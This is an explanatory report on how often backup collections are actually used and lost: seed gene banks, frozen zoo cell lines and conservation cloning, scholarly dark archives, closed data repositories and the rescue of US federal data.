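The same 85 countries regenerated about 780,000 accessions between 2012 and 2019. At that rate they could clear the backlog in roughly six years if no more seed fell below standard. That estimate is optimistic because the total includes plants that gene banks have to replant repeatedly. For roots and tubers, the number of regenerations over the eight years was 155% of the number of accessions.

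Some countries may not know how large their regeneration backlog is. The Philippines told FAO that many of its gene banks do not monitor viability, so they use the storage date and the number of seeds left to decide what to regenerate. About half of Albania's accessions belong to cross-pollinating species, which are harder to regenerate, and the country has never regenerated them. Zambia reports that an unreliable electricity supply shortens the life of its seed, which makes regeneration more urgent.

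International centres had almost as much seed to regenerate as national gene banks, but they could pay for most of it. At the end of 2019, just under 180,000 accessions, or 20%, at the CGIAR centres and the World Vegetable Center needed regeneration. The centres lacked the money for about 28,500 of these, roughly 3% of their holdings, compared with 13% for national gene banks. Seed normally ages in storage, so the size of the backlog matters less than whether there is money to clear it.

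As a result, the share of CGIAR's accessions that were ready to send out rose from 66% in 2012 to 82% in 2020. CGIAR now reports that 89% of the accessions it offers under the treaty (643,440 of 724,191) are in good enough condition and supply to distribute immediately. The comparable figure for the 20 national gene banks was 21%, though that figure also reflected legal restrictions.

Standards vary among the international centres too. IRRI had safety duplicates of 92% of its rice in 2022, while the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture in Nigeria had duplicates of only 35% of its yams at the last count, in 2019. Yams are harder to back up because they are usually duplicated as living tissue kept in a laboratory, and Svalbard takes only seeds. Crop Trust's *CIMMYT Genebank Review 2025* (2026) reports that reviewers confirmed accessions were where the database placed them in the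 cold store, but it also describes continuing problems with the health of maize seed.

### Losses on record

World statistics give the total number of accessions in gene banks, so new arrivals can hide losses. Between 2014 and 2022, the total rose for most of the crops that FAO lists, but fell by 11% for sugar cane, 10% for pistachio, 6% for plums, cherries and their relatives, and 2% for sweet potato. Gene banks usually keep these four crop groups as living plants. The totals do not show whether they fell because plants died, curators removed unwanted duplicates, or countries changed how they reported their collections.

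Crop Trust's *New FAO Report Checks Up on the Health of Crop Diversity Conservation* (2025) cites almost 400 emergencies as evidence that gene banks need a rescue fund. In FAO's report, that figure is the number of times aid programmes gave seed to farmers after droughts, floods and other crises, not the number of times gene banks themselves were in trouble.

The Philippines reports that fire and flooding destroyed part of its national gene bank's collection, and that it has had to make a major effort to collect replacements. A lost variety can be collected again only while someone still grows it. The country also reports that commercial vegetables, legumes and maize are spreading rapidly and threatening local varieties, so some of the lost accessions may be irreplaceable.

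Less dramatic losses also occur in countries at peace. Norway and Sweden have returned to the field to re-collect accessions that they had lost or needed to replace. Trinidad and Tobago regrows its accessions every year and loses a significant number in the process.

Botswana, Estonia, Lebanon, Togo and Tunisia have recovered lost material by repatriating it from other collections. Svalbard's withdrawal figures do not include these recoveries, so the vault's single emergency recall understates how often a copy held elsewhere has proved useful.

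War can endanger a collection by stopping routine work long before anyone damages the seed, as it did at ICARDA's gene bank near Aleppo. Yemen told FAO that it has been unable to test viability or regenerate seed since its war began. Its national gene bank holds about 6,800 seed accessions and reports safety duplicates for about 1,500, so more than 5,000 are ageing without a second copy. Yemen has still collected new samples during the war, mainly with project money from a fund set up under the treaty.

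Gene banks also give up some accessions deliberately. In 2022 the CGIAR centres adopted common rules for "archiving" seed that they consider a low priority. Staff leave the seed in cold storage but stop testing and regenerating it, so it survives for years and then dies. Two centres, CIAT in Colombia and ILRI in Ethiopia, have marked 6,572 accessions of forage plants for archiving because they have little or no potential for forage research. They later found that 1,380 of these accessions were already below their viability standard.

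Between 2019 and 2024, CIMMYT decided to archive around 36,300 accessions, more than the whole collection of many national gene banks. Most are barley lines from a breeding programme that ended many years ago, and the rest come from CIMMYT's wheat programme. CIMMYT has contacted organisations that might want some of the seed while it is still alive, but none has agreed to take any. If no one does, CIMMYT will eventually throw the seed away.

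## What have frozen zoos been used for?

Scientists have used cells from frozen zoos for research and to clone black-footed ferrets, an endangered species, so that lost genetic diversity could be bred back into it. Nobody has restored an extinct species from frozen cells. Crop gene banks are used far more often, partly because turning a frozen cell into an animal is much harder than sowing a seed.

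### What the collections hold

The largest collection is San Diego's Frozen Zoo, which the pathologist Kurt Benirschke founded in 1975. The San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance, which runs it, reports living cell lines (stocks of cells, each grown from one animal) from more than 11,500 animals of 1,337 species. According to the Alliance's *Frozen Zoo*, the collection also includes over 2,300 eggs and sperm from more than 470 species and subspecies.

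Most of the earliest samples came from mammals, curator Marlys Houck says in The Biologist's *Biodiversity on ice*. Amphibians have been harder to add. Lab Manager's *The Frozen Zoo* (2016) counted about 60 individual amphibians, although roughly 41% of known amphibian species are at risk of extinction.

Zoos and laboratories often take samples when an animal happens to die or need a vet. *When to cryopreserve and when to let it go?* (Brereton, Spooner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 525 studies that covered wildlife. About 26% chose what to freeze by how threatened a species was, and 23% by what was easy to obtain. The few that recommended how many animals to sample per species gave an average of 81. The San Diego collection has samples from fewer than nine animals per species on average, though almost 300 of its cell lines come from Przewalski's horses.

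Most threatened species are missing from frozen zoos. The Wildlife Society describes a 2023 study that found 965 species in the Frozen Zoo, including half of all species that are extinct in the wild but only 5% of those on the international list of threatened species. Other collections must raise that share somewhat, but nobody knows by how much because, as Brereton and colleagues point out, there is no central database of what has been frozen.

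### Black-footed ferrets

Biologists thought the black-footed ferret was extinct until 1981, when a small population turned up in Wyoming. The captive breeding programme that followed had only seven founders, the animals whose genes survive in today's population. A female named Willa died in 1988 without descendants, but San Diego's Frozen Zoo kept her cells.

To clone an animal, a technician replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a stored cell and places the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. The eggs used to clone Willa came from domestic ferrets. According to WyoFile's *Cloning of endangered ferrets moving fast making history*, the first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in December 2020 but could not breed. Two more clones, Noreen and Antonia, were born in 2023.

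Antonia had three kits in June 2024, two of which survived, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Endangered cloned ferret gives birth, in a first for conservation* (2024). The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins* reports that Antonia, Noreen and Antonia's offspring produced another 12 kits in four litters in summer 2025. Elizabeth Ann and Noreen have since died. *Five Years Later*, by Revive & Restore, the non-profit that helped lead the project, counts 15 ferrets in the breeding population that carry Willa's genes, which makes Willa the eighth founder.

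The litters matter more than the clones. A clone carries all the gene variants in Willa's cell nuclei, but each kit inherits only one of its mother's two copies of a gene. If Willa had a variant in only one copy, a given kit has a 50% chance of inheriting it. The chance that at least one kit inherits it is 75% with two kits and about 97% with five (1 − 0.5^5).

Willa's samples contain three times the genetic diversity found in living black-footed ferrets, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Advancements for Black-footed Ferret Conservation Continue with New Offspring from Cloned Ferret* (2024). So far, that diversity has helped only the captive population. The agency had no plans in 2024 to release cloned ferrets or their kits, so it is too early to tell whether Willa's genes will help ferrets survive in the wild.

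### Przewalski's horses

All living Przewalski's horses descend from 12 animals caught between 1898 and 1947. The stallion Kuporovitch, who lived from 1975 to 1998, carried an unusually large share of the genes of two of those founders. He also had a domestic horse among his ancestors, so breeders who wanted a "pure" species mostly avoided him. They bred him in only 4 of 21 possible seasons. Of the 8,316 horses born in the programme between 1978 and 2023, just 61 descended from him.

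The San Diego Zoo froze cells from a Przewalski's horse stallion in 1980. Novak, Ryder and colleagues chose him for cloning from 12 stored cell lines by calculating each one's mean kinship, or average relatedness to the living herd (*Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells*, 2025). The kinship of two animals is the chance that a gene copy picked at random from one and a copy of the same gene picked at random from the other come from the same ancestral copy. It is 0.25 for full siblings and 0.125 for half-siblings, if their parents are unrelated.

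The managed North American herd averaged 0.22, so its horses were almost as closely related as full siblings. Kuporovitch's figure was 0.09 and his sister's was slightly lower, but a stallion can have many more foals than a mare.

The team placed 11 embryos in 11 domestic mares. Seven became pregnant and two gave birth, to Kurt in August 2020 and Ollie in February 2023. Novak and colleagues published their results in February 2025, before either clone had bred, and expected both to mature between late 2025 and 2028. The clones are valuable as potential fathers, but they won't contribute to the population's next generation until they have foals.

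Their value also depends on where they breed. In herds already returned to the wild, mean kinship was 0.166 and Kuporovitch's was 0.143, so his advantage was much smaller than in North America. Ten other stored cell lines would have been better choices for those herds.

Cloning recovers nearly all of an animal's DNA. The exception is the DNA in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, because a clone's mitochondria come from the egg. Tests confirmed that Kurt's mitochondrial DNA was from a domestic horse. This should make little difference to his foals, because they will inherit their mitochondria from their mothers. The ferret clones are female, so their kits inherit domestic ferret mitochondria.

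### Research and lost species

Research is a much easier use for stored cells because it doesn't require a live birth. For example, scientists can sequence the genomes of animals that died decades ago and compare them with those of living relatives. The horse team did this with cells from several Przewalski's horses to check that Kurt matched Kuporovitch. Inside Science notes that stored cells also support work on animal diseases and stem cells.

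Bringing back an extinct species is far harder. A clone of the bucardo, a Spanish mountain goat that died out in 2000, was born in 2003 but lived only a few minutes. The Frozen Zoo has cells from one extinct bird, the Hawaiian po'ouli, according to San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *Frozen Zoo*. There is no established way to turn those cells into a living bird.

The northern white rhinoceros faces a similar problem, although it isn't extinct. The last living females, both in Kenya, are too old to reproduce, Inside Science reports. San Diego's frozen zoo has cells from 12 of these rhinos. Scientists hope to turn the frozen skin cells into stem cells, which can develop into many other cell types, and then into eggs and sperm. They would then have to fertilise the eggs and find surrogate mothers from another kind of rhino. By early 2025, mice were the only animals researchers had bred from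 eggs or sperm made this way.

A single northern white rhino calf would not restore the population, because it would have no young animals of its own kind to breed with. Willa's clones joined a species that already had a breeding programme, healthy mates and keepers who knew how to raise kits. Domestic relatives could also supply eggs and carry pregnancies. For the rhino, scientists would need to produce many calves from different cell lines. Even then, the new population would descend from at most 12 animals whose cells are stored, plus any others whose eggs or sperm survive.

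### What cloning did for old cells

When San Diego froze Kuporovitch's cells in 1980 and Willa's in 1988, nobody could clone a mammal from an adult's cells. Benirschke wrote in 1984 that cell lines would be useful for reconstructing pedigrees or when such animals "will no longer be available". Reproductive technology for most species could then use only eggs, sperm, or cells from embryos and fetuses, but most frozen wildlife cells came from adults.

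After Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, many existing samples that had been useful mainly for research became possible sources of new animals. Stem cells could have a similar effect. In 2023, scientists made working eggs from cells in a male mouse's tail, which suggests that stored cells might one day provide eggs even if no female survives, or sperm even if no male does.

Frozen zoos have been more useful for some animals than for others. No one has yet raised a healthy adult amphibian clone from an adult's cells, so many frozen frog samples are still mainly useful for research. Samples without records of their origin, pedigree and legal permissions may also be impossible to interpret or illegal to use, according to *Integrating Assisted Reproductive Technologies, Biobanking, and Genomic Rescue for Endangered Wildlife*.

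### Why counting successes misleads

The ferrets and horses are exceptions. San Diego's frozen zoo has stored cells from more than 11,500 animals, including Willa and Kuporovitch, and the horse team picked Kuporovitch because he was one of the most valuable available. These two successes are little evidence of what a typical sample could do.

Novak, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*, searched for every attempt to clone animals for conservation, including failures:

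| Stage reached | Species and subspecies |
|---|---|
| Researchers tried to produce live young | 29 |
| At least one live birth | 15 |
| Healthy adult clones | 10 |
| Clones that had offspring | 5 |
| Offspring in a conservation breeding programme | 1 |

Frozen zoos have supplied cells for cloning endangered animals, including the black-footed ferret. One failure was a gaur, a wild Asian ox, which in 2001 became the first clone of an endangered species but died after two days. In 2003, scientists cloned a banteng, another wild ox, from cells that had been frozen for 25 years. It grew up but was infertile.

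In this history, Novak and colleagues report that cloning with another species' eggs produced healthy adults in 26 of 32 species and subspecies, or 81%. But they counted only those with at least one live birth. Another 14 conservation attempts using another species' eggs produced no live births. Including them lowers the success rate to 26 of 46, or 57%.

One review concludes that most wildlife cloning projects stopped because money ran out, not because the biology was impossible. Commercial cloning supports this to some extent, since companies that kept working with cattle, horses and dogs now clone them routinely. However, the evidence on why the wildlife projects ended comes largely from the scientists who ran them, and people from Revive & Restore and San Diego, who have a stake in further cloning, helped write the review. Because the projects ended early, they can't show whether larger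 ones would have succeeded.

### Costs and weak points

Frozen sperm could save zoos a lot of money by letting them keep fewer animals. In one model of the threatened Oregon spotted frog, keeping 90% of the founders' genetic diversity in captivity for a century would take 1,826 breeding frogs and $537 million without frozen sperm. If zoos used the founders' frozen sperm in every generation, they would need only 58 frogs and $21 million. In a similar simulation for koalas, frozen sperm reduced the number of animals needed from 223 to 17.

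Zoos can make these savings only if they can reliably use the sperm. Brereton and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists understand reproductive biology well in only 0.25% of vertebrate species. For most species, a zoo would therefore have to pay for years of research before it could keep fewer animals.

Funding for storage can be short-lived. *FOGS* describes a German project that froze living cells from 91 species and tissue from another 109. The project ended in February 2024, and the cell bank has since relied on money from other projects.

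San Diego keeps duplicate samples at several sites, according to *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation*, but a loss of funding could still affect all of them. There is no worldwide list of duplicates, and outsiders can't tell how many samples freezer breakdowns have destroyed without knowing what the freezers held before.

The recoveries also relied on very few organisations. San Diego supplied the cells for both the ferrets and the horses, and a Texas company, ViaGen Pets & Equine, did the cloning. Revive & Restore says no academic laboratory could have worked at the necessary scale. Wildlife cloning therefore depends partly on skills funded by customers who paid to have pets and horses cloned.

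### The plan to store every protected species

On 25 June 2026, the US Fish and Wildlife Service announced an agreement with Colossal Biosciences, known for trying to recreate extinct animals such as the woolly mammoth. Colossal says it wants to store samples of every species protected by the US Endangered Species Act, which covers 1,662 domestic and 638 foreign species (Phelan, 2026, *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup*). The company says it already had material from about 200 species.

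The government has committed to much less. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Department of the Interior Announces New Partnership to Advance Conservation* (2026) describes a framework for identifying priority species, setting standards and training people. It does not include the target of 2,300 species or commit any federal money. The Wildlife Society reports that an earlier partnership between the agency and Revive & Restore began with 24 species.

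According to The New York Times (Zimmer and Einhorn, 2026), federal biologists will usually collect the samples, and Colossal will store them, sequence their genomes and publish the sequences for free. The company may use the material for its own biotechnology research. The agreement lasts five years, but either side can end it sooner. If either does, Colossal would keep any samples it had collected with its own money, equipment or staff.

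Colossal's chief executive, Ben Lamm, says the company will invest tens of millions of dollars. Even $50 million would provide only about $22,000 per species to collect, sequence and store samples. Gabriela Mastromonaco, chief science officer at the Toronto Zoo, called the plan a "massive endeavor" because someone has to track, trap and restrain so many animals. She also said the announcement lacked details that would be standard in many other countries, including rules on who may use the samples.

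Oliver Ryder, a geneticist at the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance, thinks it is risky to entrust the samples to a for-profit company without a long track record. Ryder works for a rival collection, but his concern is reasonable because Colossal was founded in 2021 and the samples may need care for a century. The company plans to keep duplicates eventually, but in its own buildings, so they would be exposed to the same financial risks. Lamm argues that a company with plenty of capital is more likely to preserve samples for the long term.

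### Does storage weaken the case for protecting habitat?

Some conservationists fear that politicians will treat frozen cells as a substitute for protecting land. Zimmer and Einhorn report that the administration behind the agreement has been weakening the Endangered Species Act and opening more land and water to oil, gas and fishing. In 2025 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, wrote that de-extinction technology "can help forge a future where populations are never at risk".

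This shows that officials find the idea attractive, but not that storage caused them to weaken protections. The administration also wanted more drilling for economic reasons and might have pursued the same policies without a biobank. Zimmer and Einhorn do not describe a case in which an official used stored cells to justify destroying habitat. Storage could still compete with other conservation work for staff time, because federal biologists will collect most of the samples. Colossal and the Fish and Wildlife Service both say these technologies should add to habitat protection rather than replace it.

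The ferrets show why storage would be a poor replacement. Wildlife managers returned them in 2016 to the hills near Meeteetse, Wyoming, where the species had survived in the 1980s. Plague reduced them to one confirmed animal by 2020. Managers released 18 more in 2022, but plague returned the next year. *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse* (Koshmrl, 2026) reports that surveyors spent a couple of hundred hours searching 4,000 to 5,000 acres in August 2026 and found no ferrets. Biologists suspect plague and drought, and releasing more captive-bred ferrets would remove neither.

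## How much digital material is backed up, and how often do the archives themselves disappear?

An intact copy of a digital file is as good as the original. The main dangers are that nobody made a copy, or that the organisation holding the copy shut down. Two dark archives hold most of the world's established scholarly journals, and they have opened fewer than one in 200 of their titles to readers. Many smaller journals and datasets never reached such an archive.

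### Three ways to keep a digital copy

LOCKSS (Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe), which Stanford University's libraries launched in 1999, keeps copies of the same journals at many libraries. According to Laakso, Matthias and Jahn's *Open is not forever* (2020), each library builds its own archive with the publisher's permission, and the system compares its files with those at other libraries. The system replaces any damaged copy with a good one. This protects against local disasters and unnoticed damage. Readers can also use their library's copy whenever a publisher's website is down, even for a routine outage, and there is no simple count of how often LOCKSS has been needed.

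CLOCKSS, or Controlled LOCKSS, uses the LOCKSS software to run a dark archive, where titles stay closed to readers until a board of 12 libraries and 12 publishers decides to open them. Anyone can then read them for free. Research libraries and publishers founded CLOCKSS in 2006, mainly to guard against a publisher closing or losing interest in a journal. It keeps 64 million articles and 571,545 books at 12 sites. CLOCKSS's *Extracting Triggered Content* lists three typical reasons for opening a title: a publisher drops it, a new owner decides not to put the back issues online, or there is a disaster. The 12 sites protect against a fire or flood at any one of them, but a flaw in their shared software could affect them all.

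Portico, a dark archive run by the American non-profit Ithaka, works in a similar way but keeps everything in one central system. It also opens a title if the publisher's website has a catastrophic failure lasting more than 90 days. If the journal used to charge for access, only libraries that belong to Portico can read it.

The Arctic World Archive stores data on film in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, a few hundred metres from the seed vault. The Norwegian company Piql founded it in 2017 and converts customers' files into images that look like masses of tiny QR codes. It also prints instructions on the film that people can read with a magnifier, according to the BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works*. Hackers can't alter film on a shelf, and the mine stays below freezing without cooling equipment. But storing film there doesn't help customers who send the wrong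 files or stop sending new ones.

By 2025 the Arctic World Archive had taken more than 100 deposits from over 30 countries. Its largest, in February 2026, came from more than 25 organisations, including UNESCO, according to the archive's *Largest deposit on Svalbard*. Customers request files online, and someone fetches the reel and scans it at the vault. Blocks and Files, a trade publication, reports that this could take as little as 30 minutes. The archive does not appear to publish a count of retrievals, so it is hard to say whether anyone has needed it in an emergency.

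GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software, put a snapshot of its public code from 2 February 2020 in the mine. The snapshot takes up 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film, according to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*. It includes recently active projects and popular older ones, but not the history of changes to them. GitHub later brought the total to 188 reels and added the text of Wikipedia and a guide to the technology needed to use the code (GitHub's *If you don't make it beautiful, it's for sure doomed*). The company says the film will last 1,000 years, but the snapshot contains no code written since early 2020.

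### How often dark archives open

In August 2026, CLOCKSS's *Title List* showed 83 opened titles from 21 publishers. The best available figure for its total holdings is from CLOCKSS (2024), which counted 38,409 journals and other serials, including some it had only agreed to preserve.

| Archive | Titles held | Titles opened | Share opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCKSS, 2020 | 26,000 | 64 | 0.25% |
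| Portico, 2020 | 33,803 | 138 | 0.41% |
| CLOCKSS, 2026 | about 38,400 | 83 | 0.22% |

The share of articles is even smaller. CLOCKSS (2022) counted 43,000 articles in 66 opened journals, and no opened books. If the titles opened since then are of similar size, the total is now about 54,000 articles, less than 0.1% of the articles CLOCKSS holds.

A single decision can account for much of what an archive opens, as with withdrawals from Svalbard. In December 2017 CLOCKSS opened 21 journals that the publisher SAGE had bought from a smaller company and no longer wanted to publish or host, according to Van Dyck's *The CLOCKSS Archive* (2018). Those journals make up a quarter of everything CLOCKSS has opened.

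These rates are low partly because the large, established publishers that are most likely to join CLOCKSS and Portico are also the least likely to let a journal disappear. Laakso and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found small publishers mostly turned to LOCKSS, the only one of the three they could afford. Open-access journals are free to read, so libraries have no paid subscriptions to protect. In 2019, only about four in ten journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) reported belonging to any preservation scheme.

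### Journals that vanished

Nobody keeps a complete list of journals that no longer exist, so Laakso and colleagues compared old and new editions of journal directories, including the DOAJ, to find titles that had dropped out. They then searched for each one by hand and counted an open-access journal as vanished if fewer than half of its volumes were still freely available online.

"Open Is Not Forever: A Study of Vanished Open Access Journals" found 174 journals that had vanished between 2000 and 2019. Of these, 154 were gone completely, and the rest survived in fragments on the web, in print or in subscription databases. Half had published for five years or less, and half disappeared within about two years of their last issue. The true number of vanished journals is probably much higher, because the search covered only journals that had their own serial number and had once been listed in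 a directory. The study also found almost 900 journals that had stopped publishing but were still online.

*Comment on "Open is not forever"* (2020) argues that many of the 174 lost journals may have been predatory, meaning they took authors' fees but did little or no checking of the work. The DOAJ listed some such journals until March 2014, when it tightened its rules and made every journal reapply. The timing fits, since 147 of the lost journals had published their last issue by the end of 2014. But journals that closed earlier have also had more time to vanish, and half of those lost were affiliated with a university, another research organisation or a scholarly society. Predatory publishing probably explains some of the losses, but nobody has checked how many.

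Laakso and colleagues compare their total of vanished open-access journals with the 14,068 journals then in the DOAJ, which gives a loss of 1.2%. They contrast this with the share of titles that CLOCKSS and Portico had opened, but they print those shares as 0.02% and 0.04%, ten times too low. With the correct figures, open-access journals vanished three to five times as often as the dark archives had to open a title, rather than 30 to 60 times. The comparison is still rough because most of the vanished journals were not among the 14,068.

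### Articles with no confirmed copy

An article can be at risk long before it disappears. Most new scholarly articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to the article's current web address. The publisher can update that address if the article moves, but if the publisher closes and no archive has a copy, the DOI no longer leads to the article.

In *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, Eve (2024) checked 7,438,037 works with DOIs against the catalogues of eight archives, including CLOCKSS, LOCKSS and Portico. About 58% were in at least one archive and 28% were in none. Eve excluded the other 14%, mostly because they were too new, were not journal articles or had incomplete dates. Of the remaining works, 32% had no confirmed copy.

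These percentages probably overstate the share of all scholarly articles that have no archived copy. Eve drew up to 1,000 works from each publisher registered with Crossref, the agency that issues the DOIs, so a publisher with 1,000 articles counted as much as one with several million. More than 20,000 of the publishers earn less than $1 million a year from publishing, and small publishers were less likely to use archives.

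Eve's method also missed printed journals in national libraries, copies that authors had placed in university repositories, and holdings in the French national library's digital collection. Most of the unarchived articles were presumably still on their publishers' websites too, so the 28% figure measures articles without a known backup, not lost articles.

The sampling affects the figures for publishers less, because Eve graded each publisher separately. A third had less than a quarter of their work in any archive. Only 204 of about 21,000 had at least three-quarters of their work in three or more archives. Publishers promise Crossref that they will use their "best efforts" to arrange archiving, but Eve notes that nobody enforces this and recommends penalties.

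### When a data repository closes

Scientists often deposit their measurements in research data repositories, which store them and let others download them. By January 2023, 191 (6.2%) of the 3,069 repositories in re3data, an international register, had closed. For *Disappearing repositories* (2023), Strecker, Pampel and colleagues checked each closed repository's website, and older versions saved by the Internet Archive, to find out why it had closed and where its data had gone.

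Of the 191 closed repositories, 84 named another repository that had taken over their data, and 23 still offered limited access. The other 90, or 47%, did neither, so their data may be lost. These 90 make up about 3% of all repositories in the register. Some of them may have moved their data without saying so, and depositors may have kept copies. The register probably also missed many repositories that closed before it started in 2012.

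Half of the closed repositories with known dates had lasted 12 years or less. This figure leaves out the nearly 94% of repositories that were still open, so it doesn't show how long a typical repository lasts. Strecker and colleagues also cite a study that tracked biological databases and found that, after 18 years, 75% had closed or stopped updating their content. A database that is no longer updated may still be useful, so the share that became unavailable was presumably lower.

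Strecker and colleagues found a reason for 71 of the repository closures, and most of those reasons were organisational or financial rather than technical. The operator had reorganised or considered the repository's mission complete in 37 cases, and funding had ended in 27. Five repositories closed because of technical problems and two because of hacking or other security incidents. The reasons for the other 120 closures are unknown.

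Formal certification did not always prevent closure. A repository called BIIACS opened in 2008, earned a certificate in 2013 after promising to keep its data in perpetuity, and closed in 2018 without naming a successor. Moving data to another repository does not guarantee its survival either. In three cases, the repository that took over the data later closed too, and in one of those the data could not be traced further.

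Closures can also be orderly. In 2019 the US National Library of Medicine reorganised its toxicology databases, which accounted for eight of the transfers that Strecker and colleagues found. It announced the changes beforehand, moved the data into its other services and kept a web page showing where everything had gone.

### Rescuing US government data

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, federal agencies took down data on subjects including public health, climate and gender identity. Many journalists measured the losses by the number of datasets listed on Data.gov, the government's public data catalogue. It listed 307,854 on 21 January and 305,564 about a week later, according to 404 Media's *Archivists Work to Identify and Save the Thousands of Datasets Disappearing*.

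The number of datasets on Data.gov is a poor measure of loss because the site mostly lists datasets that agencies keep on their own computers. Chris Marcum, a former White House data official, explains in Library Innovation Lab's *Libraries and Public Access to Federal Data* (2026) that when an agency grouped five datasets into one collection, the total used to fall by four even though nothing had disappeared. The total rose by 6,000 in one month of early 2025 and fell by 2,000 the next month.

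Better estimates distinguish between taking down existing data and ending its collection. Marcum's *The Integrity of Public Access to Federal Data* (2026), as cited in the Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions*, estimates that agencies removed about 3,000 to 4,000 datasets from public access. Rescuers have copies of some, and the status of others is unknown. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* counts whole data products, such as surveys, that agencies have stopped producing. By July 2026 it had documented 28, as well as hundreds of continuing datasets from which agencies had removed details such as race or gender identity.

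The government itself preserved or restored a good deal. Agencies took down data to comply with orders from Trump's first day in office, but most of it came back. A court ordered the return of an index that shows which communities are most vulnerable in a disaster, though the agency responsible no longer updates it. According to the Internet Archive, the Library of Congress, the National Archives and the Government Publishing Office also work with it and two universities to save government websites at the end of each presidential term.

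These End of Term collections began in 2004 and had gathered more than 500 terabytes by June 2024, according to the National Archives' *Announcing the 2024 End of Term Web Archive Initiative* (2024). The Internet Archive's *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive* (2025) reports that the 2024–25 round alone had collected more than 500 terabytes with a third of the work still to do. However, saving a web page doesn't necessarily save the database behind it.

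Universities and volunteers made separate copies of US government data. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab copied more than 311,000 datasets linked from Data.gov, totaling almost 18 terabytes. The Data Rescue Project, a volunteer group led largely by data librarians, saved over 2,500 datasets from more than 90 agencies in its first year, with help from over 900 volunteers (Data Rescue Project's *A Year in Data Rescue*). By late April 2026 it had archived more than 3,000 items, which had been downloaded over 18,900 times, according to a Guardian article excerpted in beSpacific's *The race to save US government datasets before they're deleted*. That averages about six downloads per item, though some downloads may be automated or from people making another copy.

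The clearest recovery involved more than 400 maps of hospitals, highways and other infrastructure that emergency responders use in disasters. The Department of Homeland Security took the collection offline in summer 2025. Two outside groups then built a new public version from copies that volunteers had saved.

In 2017, during Trump's first term, volunteers copied environmental and climate data that they feared would disappear. In NewsJunkie's *Lynda Kellam on the Data Rescue Project*, Kellam, one of the project's organisers, says much of it was never taken down. That experience made her group slower to act in October 2024. When health data went offline three months later, researchers began asking their librarians for help.

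A copy of a survey's past data cannot replace the survey once it ends, because nobody is collecting new answers. Outsiders have kept a few datasets going by paying for the work. The non-profit Climate Central hired the government researcher behind a discontinued record of billion-dollar weather disasters and rebuilt the record. No outside group could do the same for a police misconduct database that was shut down, because it depended on records held inside federal law-enforcement agencies.

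The law offers little protection against further removals. It sets out how agencies must add information to Data.gov but not whether or how they may remove it, and it does not explicitly require them to keep earlier versions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026).

### The Internet Archive

Much of the evidence of what other archives have lost depends on the Internet Archive, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its Wayback Machine lets people look up old versions of web pages, and passed one trillion saved pages in 2025. Laakso and colleagues used it to work out when journals had vanished, and Strecker and colleagues used it to learn why repositories had closed. Reporters used it to track the Data.gov count.

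The Keepers Registry, an international register of archived journals and other serials, lists 6,532 titles that only the Internet Archive holds, according to figures that Eve cites. The Internet Archive relies on donations, grants and fees that libraries and other institutions pay it to save websites and scan books. No government or other institution has promised to take over if these sources of income fail.

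Two lawsuits put that income at risk. Four large publishers sued the Archive in 2020 for lending scanned books. They won in 2023 and again on appeal in September 2024, and the Archive removed more than 500,000 books from its lending library. Record companies sued the Archive in 2023 over its digital copies of old 78 rpm records and sought hundreds of millions of dollars in damages, many times its annual budget. They settled in September 2025 on undisclosed terms. A large award could have taken the money that keeps the Wayback Machine running, even though neither case was about it.

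In October 2024 hackers stole account details for about 31 million of the Internet Archive's users, while another attack flooded its website with traffic. The Archive took its services offline and said its collections were safe. The Wayback Machine returned within about a week, but at first people could not use it to save new pages. The attacks came about four weeks before the US presidential election, while the End of Term partners were collecting federal websites.

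The Internet Archive has placed earlier End of Term collections on Filecoin, a storage network spread across many independent operators, and plans to add the newest one. These copies would help if the Archive's own computers failed, but someone would still need to maintain the index and software that make billions of saved pages searchable.

### Why cheap storage did not solve the problem

Harvard's copy of the Data.gov datasets would fit on a single large hard drive, but storage at the scale of the whole web can be expensive. Tom's Hardware, in a headline reproduced by beSpacific, says internet archives are struggling because the AI boom has sent drive prices soaring. Archives also have costs beyond storage, since much of their work is hard to automate. Around 2020, Portico charged libraries $1,600 to $25,500 a year and publishers $250 to $82,000, according to Laakso and colleagues.

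People have to describe the data they save, so Data Rescue Project volunteers write a short explanation of what each dataset measures. Frank Donnelly, a university data librarian who volunteers for the project, told The Guardian that downloading and copying information is "not really preserving it".

Legal rights also take time to sort out. When a librarian at Johns Hopkins University tried to save an early online journal of clinical trials, its owner, Taylor & Francis, gave permission but had no copy of the articles. The university supplied some of them, but Portico still could not find them all, Knowledgespeak reports. Alicia Wise of CLOCKSS wrote, after the archive opened the chemistry journal *Heterocycles*, that even a planned opening can involve several organisations, countries and languages.

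Someone must also choose what to save. Data.gov lists over 500,000 datasets, but Marcum thinks federal agencies probably hold about ten times as many, some of them still on paper. The Data Rescue Project first tried to copy whatever seemed most at risk, then became more selective when removals slowed in late 2025. Laakso and colleagues found that the number of serials in journal preservation schemes rose from 16,558 in 2011 to 43,647 in 2019. The number in existence grew just as fast, so the share preserved stayed at around 16%, although many of these serials are not scholarly journals.

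File formats and equipment change too. In 1986, for the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, the BBC published a modern version on two laser discs. About a million people contributed, many of them schoolchildren who wrote about their local area. The discs needed a special player and a particular type of computer, and both soon became rare. By 2002, few people could read the discs.

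The discs themselves still worked. That year, researchers at the universities of Leeds and Michigan demonstrated software that imitated the original computer, using data they had copied from the discs with a surviving player. The BBC put much of the material online in 2011 and closed the site in 2018. The UK's National Archives keeps a copy in its web archive.

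## When is it rational to keep something that will probably never be needed?

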